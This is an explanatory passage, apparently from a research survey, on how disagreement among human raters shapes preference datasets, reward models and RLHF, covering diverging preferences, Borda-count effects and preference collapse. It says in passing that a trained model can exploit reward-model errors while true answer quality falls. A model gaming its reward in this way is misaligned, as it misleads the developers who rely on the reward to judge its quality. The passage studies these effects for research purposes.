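Accents may also matter. In *CodecMOS-Accent* (Huang, Sanders and Cooper, 2026), 25 listeners scored 4,000 clips of English speech in ten accents. Most were synthetic or had been compressed.

| What listeners scored | Same accent as the speaker | Different accent |
|---|---|---|
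| Naturalness, all clips | 3.62 | 3.49 |
| Naturalness, original human recordings only | 4.15 | 4.03 |
| Similarity of accent to a reference clip, all clips | 4.24 | 3.96 |
| Similarity of accent, original human recordings only | 4.83 | 4.65 |

The difference in naturalness was statistically significant for the full set but not for the human recordings alone. Nineteen of the 25 listeners were American, so the "same accent" scores come mostly from Americans listening to Americans. The synthesisers may produce better American speech because they learned mainly from it, and Huang and colleagues suggest something similar. Comparing American and other listeners on the same clips would separate the two explanations, but the panel had only three English listeners, two Canadians and one Scot.

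The listener groups mostly ranked the systems alike. For naturalness, a group's average rank correlation with the others ranged from 0.52 for Welsh speakers to 0.90 for South African speakers, although these averages leave out correlations that weren't significant. The accent and gender groups therefore differ mainly in how high they score, and much of that difference would cancel when someone compares two responses.

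### Why raters prefer different responses

Having raters compare responses removes differences in how strictly they score, but not differences in what they prefer. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the reasons raters disagreed in two datasets of responses to open-ended requests, most of them from real users. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four people who marked a slight or significant preference or a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each scored by three to five raters, and the researchers inferred preferences from the difference between each rater's two helpfulness scores. NVIDIA's original release of HelpSteer2 had about 10,000 pairs because the company left out those with high disagreement.

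The researchers called a pair *diverging* if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who significantly preferred it.

From 100 diverging pairs in each dataset, they identified ten causes of disagreement and grouped them into four classes. Three of them then labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset, with moderate agreement (a κ of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2). The shares add up to more than 100% because disagreement over a pair can have several causes.

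| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The request has more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model says it is able to do | 4% | 4% |
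| Refusals | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements, broken output and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

The shares are rough estimates because the samples are small. A true share of 20% could easily appear as 10% or 30% in a sample of 50. The shares also depend on the researchers' judgement, because they assigned the causes by reading the pairs themselves.

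Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, not rater error, but that can't be inferred from how often raters disagree. In the three-day retest in the previous section, 68% of choices stayed the same, as would happen if each person made their usual choice 80% of the time. Four such people with identical tastes would still disagree on 59% of pairs (1 − 0.8⁴ − 0.2⁴). The case for real differences therefore depends on the causes of disagreement, which are plausible reasons for sensible people to differ.

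The causes also need different remedies. One request in HelpSteer2 told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described what such a server does, and the other was just a command prompt awaiting input. Two raters might pick different responses only because they guessed differently about what the user meant. The user could clarify this in a sentence, and neither rater would need to change their mind about anything important.

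Preferences about style are more personal. In MultiPref, someone asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and raters chose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. A preference for short answers may last for years, but it rarely conflicts with anyone else's, because a chatbot can give different people answers of different lengths. Raters may also want more detail for one question than for another, so a disagreement over length in one pair doesn't prove that their tastes differ in general.

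Disagreements over refusals come closest to a conflict of values. For example, when a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one response says there are none and another lists some. Raters who prefer different responses may disagree about how people should treat animals. Such cases were fairly common in MultiPref and almost absent from HelpSteer2, so how much moral disagreement a dataset contains depends heavily on the requests its developers choose. When raters disagree because of factual errors, though, averaging is often a good idea, because one rater may have spotted a mistake the others missed.

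### Reward models that can't see the split

A reward model would at least reflect disagreement if it gave a smaller gap in reward to pairs that raters disagreed on than to pairs with unanimous ratings. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on each dataset, once with majority labels and once with every rater's label included separately, then evaluated them on 500 new pairs from each dataset.

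They measured success with AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen pair with strongly divided raters gets a smaller reward gap than a randomly chosen pair on which raters agreed. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Their four Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Two much larger public reward models, tested only on MultiPref, scored 0.49 and 0.40. All these models predicted individual raters' choices better than chance, with accuracies between 64% and 68%, but their reward gaps were not useful for predicting when raters would disagree.

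Including every label pulls the reward gap towards zero for pairs with evenly split votes, which should have helped. But the network has to predict the split from the text of responses it has never seen. If most raters like detail, it may learn to reward length and give its largest gaps to pairs where one response is much longer. Length is also the most common source of disagreement in both datasets. This could explain why the results were slightly worse than guessing, though the experiments don't test it. Models that predict a spread of rewards instead of a single number did better, scoring up to 0.65.

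One AI judge named a winner about as often when MultiPref's raters disagreed (74% of pairs) as when they agreed (73%). When raters were divided between a response that complied with a potentially harmful request and one that refused, the judge chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A model deliberately trained to be cautious would therefore lose many comparisons on which people disagreed.

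### When several answers are acceptable

Raters who choose different responses might not object to each other's choices. One person may say Malaysia became independent in 1957, when Malaya gained independence from Britain, and another may say 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this example to argue that choosing a single winner discards good answers.

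In one study, 20 Malaysians judged responses to 107 requests on locally sensitive subjects. Each request had three responses and three raters, who accepted or rejected each response separately. For 85 of the requests (79%), at least two of the three responses were each accepted by a majority. A preference label would have recorded one of these as better than another, and a reward model trained on that label would have learned to score the other lower, with no information that most raters had accepted it.

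The 79% doesn't show that the raters belonged to different cultural groups or had different points of view. They accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If every judgement were an independent draw with that probability, a majority would accept a given response 72% of the time, and about 80% of requests would have at least two responses that a majority accepted. The participants' written reasons, some of which mention local customs or practical needs, are better evidence of differing viewpoints.

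Chua and colleagues also report that picking one winner per request made the response in position A look dominant. It won 57 requests, against 36 for B and 14 for C, although majorities accepted the three about equally often (79, 80 and 73 times). Ties may explain much of this, since they are common with only three yes-or-no votes per response. If the three positions were equally acceptable and ties went to the earlier letter, A would win about 56 requests, B 31 and C 19. An arbitrary rule for ties can thus give a reward model a preference that no rater expressed.

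### The line between offensive and hateful

Raters may also agree about what is wrong with a text but disagree about how serious it is. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 online posts, each labelled by three crowdworkers as hateful, offensive or normal. Half of the 1,892 posts in the test set had at least one dissenting label. In 42.6% of these posts, the raters were divided only between "hateful" and "offensive".

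HateXplain also records which words led raters to their decision. On posts disputed between "hateful" and "offensive", two raters who chose different labels highlighted similar words, with an average overlap of 0.59 on a scale where 1 means identical selections. The average for raters who chose the same label was 0.57, which is not a significant difference. Some pairs of raters highlighted the same words and still chose different labels.

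This makes careless reading an unlikely explanation for most of the disagreement. Muhumuza and colleagues think the raters had different thresholds for what counts as hateful. The thresholds could differ because the raters had different values, or because they understood the word "hateful" differently, which would be a difference in scale use. An undecided rater who highlighted a slur and then picked one of the two labels almost at random would produce the same data. With three raters per post and no information about their backgrounds, the dataset isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

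Training on the majority labels made the classifiers overconfident. They matched the majority on 80% of posts with unanimous labels and 58% of disputed ones. Some drop was inevitable, since no classifier can reliably predict how a two-to-one vote will go. But on posts disputed between the two harmful categories, the classifier's average confidence in its wrong answers was still 71%. The researchers suspect that reward models have the same problem, but they didn't test any.

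### Experts and crowdworkers

Companies have to choose whom to hire as raters, and the MultiPref dataset can be used to measure how much that choice matters. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of its 10,461 pairs of responses from six language models. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared the two pools of raters.

Each pool has only two people, so many "majorities" depend on a rule for breaking ties. The two experts disagreed with each other on half of the pairs. Jha therefore concentrated on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The pools' verdicts differed on 23.6% of these, usually because one pool called a tie. On 9.2%, or about 265 pairs, the pools named opposite winners. In a smaller dataset, where a benchmark's creators and a group of recruited experts judged the same responses, the figure was similar, at 8.5%.

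In both datasets, however, the six models ranked in the same order whichever pool supplied the labels. Reversals in favour of one model largely cancelled reversals against it.

Disagreements between groups of raters can cancel out in a model ranking and still change what a reward model learns. Suppose that in ten of 100 comparisons between models X and Y, crowdworkers prefer a reassuring response and experts prefer a precise one. X wrote the reassuring response in five of the ten, and Y wrote it in the other five. If experts replace the crowdworkers, each model loses five wins and gains five others, so their win rates don't change. But a reward model is trained on the text without the name of the model that wrote it, and all ten changed labels now favour precision, so it will learn to reward precise answers more. If the ten reversals had nothing in common, they would act more like random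 errors and mostly weaken whatever preference the reward model learned.

Jha hasn't tested this on reward models, but all three AI judges in the study agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A company that reports how often its judge agrees with "humans" should therefore say who those humans are.

The unchanged ranking was also partly luck. Switching pools moved the models' win rates by up to 2.8 percentage points, and two neighbouring models were only 0.8 points apart. Jha estimated that those two had a 38% chance of changing places. When Jha resampled the pairs and recalculated both rankings, the two rankings differed in 28% of the trials. A change is more likely with more models, because they are closer together. With ten models spread evenly over the same range, the estimated chance of a changed ranking rises to 86%, and with twenty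 it is almost certain. These estimates assume that the shifts are independent and roughly bell-shaped, which can't be properly confirmed with only six models.

Two raters per pool are too few to show that experts and crowdworkers want different things. Suppose all four raters of a pair of responses have the same taste and make their usual choice 80% of the time. Both pools are then unanimous for the same response in 41% of pairs and for opposite responses in 2 × 0.8² × 0.2², or 5%. The pools would therefore disagree in 5/46, or about 11%, of the pairs where both are unanimous. The calculation ignores ties, but it shows that ordinary inconsistency could produce a figure like 9.2%. Experts may also disagree with crowdworkers because they notice errors that crowdworkers miss, which is a difference in knowledge rather than values.

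A simple check would be to regroup the four raters into two pairs, each with one expert and one crowdworker. If these pairs contradicted each other as often as the original pools did, expertise would have little to do with the reversals.

### Group differences and individual differences

Age seems to affect which models people prefer. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) compares rankings of language models across groups of users. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places. The average difference was 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older people and came first among them.

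But shifts in rank can exaggerate differences in preference. As Jha's estimates show, closely matched models change places when their win rates change slightly. Rankings from small groups also vary more by chance.

Surveys measure the same thing more directly, as the share of the variation in people's answers that their group explains. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles and about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks.

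Even when group membership explains 10% of the variation in attitudes, the groups overlap a great deal. With two equally large groups and bell-shaped attitudes, a random member of the more traditional group would be more traditional than a random member of the other group about 68% of the time. If membership explains only 1.5%, the figure is 57%, compared with 50% by chance. These are political attitudes, not preferences between chatbot responses, but they suggest that giving each demographic group its own average would still hide most of the disagreement. Simulated raters would hide more of it, because when language models answered as if they were survey respondents, political views explained 60 to 69% of the variation in their answers about gender roles.

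Comparing differences between groups of raters with differences within them requires many raters per item and a record of who they are. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes a dataset collected for this purpose. Many people judged the safety of each chatbot conversation, and the data include the distribution of votes by gender, age and ethnic group. The raters did not say which of two responses they preferred.

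The largest study of preferences comes from Meta. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose among four responses to everyday requests. For most requests, the researchers had written or edited three of the responses to differ along one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey: traditional and religious values to secular ones, or economic and physical security to self-expression. One of these three was balanced, and the fourth response was unedited output from a language model.

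The researchers averaged each person's choices to place them on both dimensions. People in every country varied widely, and a substantial share fell into each of the four combinations of values, so nationality alone would be a poor guide to what someone wanted. But their positions had a single peak, around the balanced middle.

Part of that variation must be chance. Each person saw 20 requests, of which perhaps seven concerned any one dimension. If everyone in a country chose at random among the three edited responses, their average positions would also form a single peak in the middle, at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.15. Comparing each person's position on half of the requests with their position on the other half would show how much of the variation is consistent.

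The same study found that ordinary preference data may miss disagreement altogether because the responses are too alike. The researchers gave the requests to 21 language models, and in English nearly all the responses leaned towards secular and self-expressive values. In 60 to 80% of cases, a set of four responses from one model had none that leaned towards tradition, or none that leaned towards security. If a grieving user asks for support and both responses are secular, a religious rater can only choose the better secular one, which may be the one everyone else chooses.

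Asking a model to write four responses that represent diverse values raised the share of sets with at least one traditional response from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one that favoured security from 30% to 53%. Zhang, Milli and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of about 233,000 comparisons by people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of responses. That is enough to see whether opinion on a set is divided, but not to measure small differences between groups on that set.

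## What one reward model learns from people who disagree

A developer who trains one reward model on everybody's labels gets a compromise between the raters, even if nobody has decided what that compromise should be. It differs from the average of what people want, and the difference can change which response scores highest.

### From many choices to one score

Suppose 60% of raters prefer response A to response B by 2 units of utility, meaning how much a person values a response, and 40% prefer B by 4 units. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a person in the first group picks A with probability σ(2), or 88.1%, and a person in the second with probability σ(−4), or 1.8%. B has the higher average utility, because A's average advantage over B is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4.

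Across the whole panel, however, A wins 0.6 × 88.1% + 0.4 × 1.8% = 53.6% of the comparisons. The best-fitting reward gap is therefore log(0.536/0.464), or 0.14, in A's favour. More labels would only make this estimate more precise.

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) states the general problem that labels determine the average of σ(L), where L is the difference in utility for a randomly chosen person, while average utility depends on the average of L. The two averages can favor different options because σ flattens out at both ends. Someone who prefers B by 4 units picks it 98.2% of the time, so a much stronger preference would hardly change their votes. Even if the minority's preference for B were infinitely strong, A would still win 52.8% of the comparisons.

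For weak preferences, σ is almost a straight line, so the problem nearly disappears. If the two groups' preferences were 0.2 and 0.4 units instead of 2 and 4, the fit would put B ahead by 0.038, close to its lead of 0.04 in average utility.

This makes the effect of tired raters harder to predict. The coin-flip lapses described in the section on fatigue weaken a preference without reversing it. If one answer in five were a coin flip, A would still win 52.9% of the time. But tiredness might instead halve people's sensitivity to differences, so that preferences of 2 and 4 units produce the choices normally expected from preferences of 1 and 2. A would then win 48.6% of the time, and the reward model would rank B first although nobody's values had changed. No published experiment shows which kind of inconsistency fatigue causes in preference labelling.

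### A hidden Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the pooled fit ranks responses by their Borda count, the voting rule based on how often each response beats the others. The proof is short. At the lowest loss, no small change to a single response's score can help, and setting the derivative for response a to zero gives

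Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b P(a preferred to b).

The left side adds up the wins the model predicts for a, and the right side adds up the wins raters actually give it. A response with more actual wins must therefore have more predicted wins, which requires a higher score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace this equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments.

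The theorem assumes a finite set of responses, unlimited labels, and equally frequent comparisons of every pair. It also lets each response take any score, with a small penalty to keep the scores finite. Halpern and colleagues give a version for responses that appear at different rates, in which each opponent counts in proportion to how often it appears.

If raters choose without error, each in effect contributes the share of other responses that they rank below a given one. How much they like that response matters only if it changes the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families. Information about Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students, slightly annoys most users but is extremely valuable to a few. It loses most comparisons, so the reward model learns to score it low.

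They also prove that the pooled fit ranks responses by average utility if each person's departures from the average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for every response, excluding some unusual distributions. Disagreement then behaves like ordinary noise. The same-distribution condition fails when one response divides people sharply and another is acceptable to everybody.

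Their evidence from real preference labels comes from data that mixes criteria rather than groups of people. They trained reward models on the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of Anthropic's public dataset, separately and together. They then tested whether each model scored a harmful answer higher than a safe one on "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful.

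| Labels used for training | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model's 25.1% came out of the mixture without anyone choosing it as a reasonable balance between the two aims. This shows that pooling can strike a balance by accident, but it doesn't test the Borda theorem, because a neural network with limited data doesn't meet the assumptions. (In a small artificial problem that came closer to meeting them, the learned scores did follow the Borda count.)

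### How a third response changes the winner

Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and everyone always chooses according to their ranking. If the developer compares only A and B, A wins 60% of the time and gets the higher score. If the developer adds C and compares all three pairs equally often, B comes first, even though no rater has changed their mind about A and B. A wins 60% of its comparisons against each opponent, so 60% overall. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, so 70% overall.

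Solving the equations for this example gives B a score 0.31 above A's and C a score 1.24 below A's. These scores get all three pairs wrong by a wide margin.

| Pair | Raters who prefer the first | Share the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 42% |
| A and C | 60% | 78% |
| B and C | 100% | 82% |

No set of three scores could match all three shares. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), the condition for an exact fit is that the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The first example had an exact solution because two responses can't form such a cycle. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that when people with different preferences each follow the Bradley–Terry model, the group generally doesn't.

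When an exact fit is impossible, the result depends on how often each pair is compared. According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026), training minimises the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed and predicted choice probabilities, weighting each pair by how often it appears. In the example with A, B and C, if A and B appear equally often, A leads when C makes up less than a fifth of the sampled responses, and B leads when C makes up more.

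The threshold can be much lower. Shirali and colleagues describe two equally large groups and three responses, where raising the third response's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the first two. But those two were almost tied, since the one that fell behind won only 50.2% of their direct comparisons. A small change in sampling is less likely to overturn a clear lead.

They also applied the calculation to a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. They treated the answers as competing responses, and Republicans, Democrats and everyone else as three types of rater. "Not too likely" had the highest Borda count, although it was only the second or third choice of each group, while "Not at all likely" had the highest average utility. Shifting a fifth of the sampling weight between answers changed the Borda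 winner. They estimated the utilities from how many people gave each answer, not from comparisons, so the example only shows that realistic divisions of opinion can produce such reversals.

Range-equalizing bias also makes a score depend on the other items in a test, but in that case listeners give different ratings when the range changes. With the reward model, every rater's choice between A and B stays the same, and the dependence comes from how the model is fitted. A developer who kept the labels could recover the 60% by fitting A and B alone. Reanalysing biased listening scores can't recover unbiased ones, because nobody recorded how the listeners would have rated the clip in another test.

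Language models make this problem worse by producing many versions of the same answer. In the example with A, B and C, a few paraphrases of C could raise its share above a fifth and put B ahead of A. Halpern and colleagues discuss a proof that standard reward learning is sensitive to such near-duplicates. Removing exact copies doesn't solve the problem, because two answers can say the same thing in different words.

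How the developer combines the labels can also change which response comes first, even when the raters' opinions stay the same. B comes first if the developer keeps every vote, but if several people judge each pair and the developer keeps only the majority label, A comes first because it beats both B and C. Halpern and colleagues identify the majority-label method as the Copeland rule, which counts how many opponents a response beats by majority.

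In a real network, responses also share parameters, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem about reward models that compute scores as weighted sums of fixed features. In some cases, such a model ranks one response above another even though every rater prefers the second. This can happen because training fits one set of weights to all the comparisons, and misordering a unanimous pair can lower the total loss. The Borda theorem rules this out only when every response can have its own score.

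### From a small lead to nearly every answer

The reward gap of 0.14 in the first example is harmless at the reward-modelling stage. But in the ideal solution of the final training stage, it multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by e^(0.14/β), where β is again the strength of the penalty for moving away from that model.

| β | A's share if the reference model writes A and B equally often | A's share if the reference model writes B 19 times as often |
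|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 81% | 18% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 48% |
| 0.02 | 99.9% | 98.5% |

With β = 0.05 and equal starting odds, a 54–46 split among the raters becomes a 95–5 split among the model's answers. As β approaches zero, the share of the higher-scored response approaches 100%, however small its lead. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, call this *preference collapse*. The second column shows that the starting model also matters. A response that the starting model rarely writes needs a larger reward gap or a weaker penalty to become common.

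Real training stops short of this ideal, but it can also amplify mistakes. If a developer collected 100 labels on this pair, B would win a majority by chance about one time in five, and training would then push the model towards B. The developer would need about 750 labels for the 95% interval for the gap to exclude zero. Reward models get around this by combining evidence from similar pairs, which works only as well as the network identifies which pairs are similar.

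Raheja and Pochhi describe two further departures from the ideal. As the language model moves away from the reference model, its reward can keep rising while the real quality of its answers peaks and then falls, because it has begun to exploit errors in the reward model. Direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model, tends to overfit when one response always wins, as happens when each pair has only one label. A network that memorises those labels predicts a near-certain winner even for pairs on which people were almost evenly split.

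### What one vote per person leaves out

A better formula can't recover average utility from the same labels. If everybody in a second population preferred A by 0.14 units, A would win 53.6% of the comparisons, just as it did with the divided panel. But average utility is higher for A in the second population and for B in the divided panel. Any rule that picks a winner from one anonymous label per person must therefore be wrong about one of the two groups.

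Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a version of this impossibility for people who always choose the response they value more. Shirali and colleagues extended it to any choice model in which the probability of choosing a response changes smoothly with the difference in utility. Both results allow utilities to vary between people in any way.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, reached a more hopeful answer with a more restrictive model. They assume that each response has known features and that people differ only in the weight they give to each feature. One comparison per person is then enough to find the response with the highest average utility, because comparisons of different responses all provide information about the same few weights. The impossibility proofs allow no such connection between responses. Measuring how unequally a response's benefits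 are spread still requires each person to make two comparisons, or one graded comparison, such as "slightly better" or "much better". Some datasets already include such grades, although raters use them differently, which would complicate the calculation.

How much average utility could a developer lose by ignoring these limits? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by dividing the best achievable average utility by what a method actually achieves. They put every utility between 0 and 1 and assume that a person prefers one response to another with probability σ(η × the difference in utility), where a larger η means more consistent choices. With one comparison per person, every method has a ratio of at least

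(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η))/(1 − e^(−η))

for some population. At η = 1, this is 1.08. At η = 6, where a person picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 in 99.8% of comparisons, it is about 3. The ratio describes the least favourable population, not a typical one. For large η, the Borda count's worst case is at least about twice this minimum.

Gölz and colleagues found that adding the penalty for moving away from the reference model can make the ratio for standard RLHF grow exponentially with η. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues traced this growth to a mismatch between the responses that raters compare and the responses that the reference model writes. They found that when the two sets of responses have the same distribution, a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards has a worst case within a constant factor of the best possible. The paper's lay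 summary concludes that RLHF doesn't usually break down just because users differ. Some mismatch seems likely in practice, though, since developers often reuse public labels on responses from other companies' models.

### Asking again, or offering a third option

Asking raters the same question twice can distinguish the two populations, which look the same when each rater answers only once. In the divided population, a rater who sees the same pair twice picks different responses only 14% of the time, while two different raters disagree 49.7% of the time. In the united population, both figures are 49.7%, because everyone is nearly indifferent. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that the difference between these two rates measures lasting disagreement. If each choice counts as +1 or −1, the difference is half the variance of raters' average choices.

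Saravanan and colleagues add that a forced choice can hide people who would rather call a tie or choose neither response. A 50–50 vote could come from hesitant raters, two firm camps, or a panel with no preference. Asking each rater the same question twice separates the firm camps from the hesitant raters, and a "neither" option reveals the people without a preference. The team tested this only on simulated data, and their proof assumes that a rater's two answers are independent, which fails if people remember what they chose.

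Finding average utility takes more repetition. Aiyer and Shao ask each person to compare the same pair d times for the same task. Someone who picks A every time would seem to have an infinitely strong preference, so they replace the usual estimate with a finite one,

H(W) − H(d − W), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0.

W is the number of times the person picked A. Picking A three times out of three gives an estimate of 1.83, and picking it two times out of three gives 0.5. As d grows, the average of these estimates over many people approaches the average utility difference.

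In the 60–40 example, this method favours A when each person answers once, three times or ten times. It first favours B at twelve repetitions, but by a margin that only an enormous panel could detect. The number of repetitions required grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that the method must detect. Halving Δ adds a fixed number of repetitions, whereas it may roughly quadruple the number needed by a simpler method that estimates each person's utility and averages the results. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do better than logarithmic growth in the worst case. One of their methods varies the number of repetitions at random and needs only a constant number on average.

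Existing data fall far short of this. Aiyer and Shao note that a January 2024 dataset from Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and a user's votes may be on different pairs or tasks. People asked the same question twelve times would probably also remember their earlier answers or stop paying attention.

Adding a third response to each comparison may be easier. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, consider a population in which half the people have exactly opposite tastes to the other half. Their choices between any two responses then split 50–50, as they would if nobody had any preference. But if each person picks the best of three responses, one choice per person can be enough to work out how tastes are distributed.

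Suppose half the raters value a blunt, a neutral and a gentle answer at −3, 0 and 3, while the other half value them at 3, 0 and −3. When offered all three, the whole group picks the neutral answer only 4.7% of the time and each of the others 47.6% of the time. Raters who valued all three equally would pick each a third of the time.

The general result requires utilities that are weighted sums of known features, a very large number of people, and enough variety among the responses. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) similarly concludes that whether people who like one response also tend to like another can be learned from choices among three responses but not from choices between two. These methods estimate how common each kind of taste is, but one anonymous choice still gives little information about the person who made it.

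### Is the pooled score a fair vote?

Most of these results use average utility as the benchmark, which a developer could reasonably reject. Elections give each person one vote however strongly they feel, and few people consider that a mistake. In the first example, choosing A, which the majority prefers, treats the raters as equals. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving more weight to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

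Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether we can say that one person's preference for B is twice as strong as another's preference for A. The Bradley–Terry model makes this comparison by treating the consistency of people's choices as the strength of their preferences, so someone who cares deeply about a difficult moral question and hesitates over it appears almost indifferent. The claim that B is better by 0.4 units depends on accepting this measure.

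Utilities can also be combined in ways other than averaging. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with a response worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but the first response ranks higher under a rule that multiplies utilities or one that prioritizes the worst-off person.

But such rules are hard to apply to preference labels, because adding a constant to all of one person's utilities doesn't change their choices. If we add 10 to all the utilities of the people in the second half, the worst-off person gets 2 from the first response and 3 from the second, so the worst-off rule now selects the second. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted average avoids this kind of arbitrariness, and they see no good reason to weight people unequally.

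One defence of the Borda count is that it favours compromise. In the example with A, B and C, the winner B is everyone's first or second choice, while A is the last choice of 40% of raters. A developer who wants to avoid answers that many people strongly dislike might well prefer B, even though a majority would choose A in a direct vote. Critics reply that this also rewards blandness. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally large groups judging summaries. One strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries have the highest Borda count but the lowest average utility.

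The medium summary leads in the fitted scores by only about 0.013. If the reference model writes all three lengths equally often and β is 0.05, the ideal solution produces medium summaries 39% of the time. A model trained on average utility would almost never produce them.

The word "compromise" overstates how well minorities are protected. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives an example, in an appendix, of two responses where 90% of people slightly prefer one and the other 10% find that same one deeply offensive. The offensive response wins 56% of comparisons. With only two responses, the Borda count is a majority vote, with no third response to show how far down the minority would rank the offensive one.

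Even someone who accepts majority voting or compromise may object to how fitting one reward model to everyone's pooled labels carries them out. The outcome can depend on how many paraphrases of an answer a language model happened to write, and people who label more pairs have more influence, whereas an ordinary election has known candidates and gives each voter the same say.

The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example with A, B and C, supporters of A could falsely claim to prefer C to B. If more than 20% of all raters did this, B's total would fall below 1.2 and A would win. Paid raters who see one pair at a time would struggle to plan this, but an organised group voting on a public comparison site might manage it.

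## Telling value disagreement from fatigue and other causes

An even vote can come from two firm camps or from a panel choosing at random. Market researchers faced this problem long before anyone trained a chatbot. Moody, of the American firm Burke Marketing Research, imagines a taste test in which 55% of 250 people prefer one oatmeal recipe and 45% prefer the other. A manager might sell both to suit two kinds of customer, but one would be enough if most of the tasters couldn't tell the recipes apart.

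On a five-point scale, the distribution of scores can hint at why raters disagree. *Describing Subjective Experiment Consistency by p-Value P–P Plot* (Nawała, Janowski and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a clip that receives nine 1s, no 2s, ten 3s and five 4s. The missing 2s suggest that the panel mixed two groups, perhaps experts and beginners. A vote between two responses can't reveal such a gap, so the only way to learn more from the same people is to ask them again.

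### Asking the same person twice

The measure of lasting disagreement from the previous section, retest agreement minus agreement between raters, has a short derivation. Let p_i be the chance that rater i chooses response A, and μ the average of p_i over all raters. As in the three-day retest, two independent answers from rater i match with probability

p_i² + (1 − p_i)² = 1 − 2p_i + 2p_i².

Averaging over raters gives the retest agreement, 1 − 2μ + 2 × (mean of p_i²). Answers from two different raters, i and j, match with probability p_i·p_j + (1 − p_i)(1 − p_j), which averages 1 − 2μ + 2μ² over randomly chosen pairs of people. Subtracting the second average from the first leaves

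retest agreement − agreement between raters = 2 × (mean of p_i² − μ²) = 2 × variance of p_i.

The variance is zero if everyone has the same chance of choosing A, whatever that chance is, and it increases as people's lasting tendencies differ more.

| Panel | Votes for A | Retest agreement | Agreement between raters | Variance of p_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has p = 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
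| Half have p = 0.95, half have p = 0.05 | 50% | 90.5% | 50% | 0.2025 |
| Moody's tasters | 55% | 68% | 50.5% | 0.088 |

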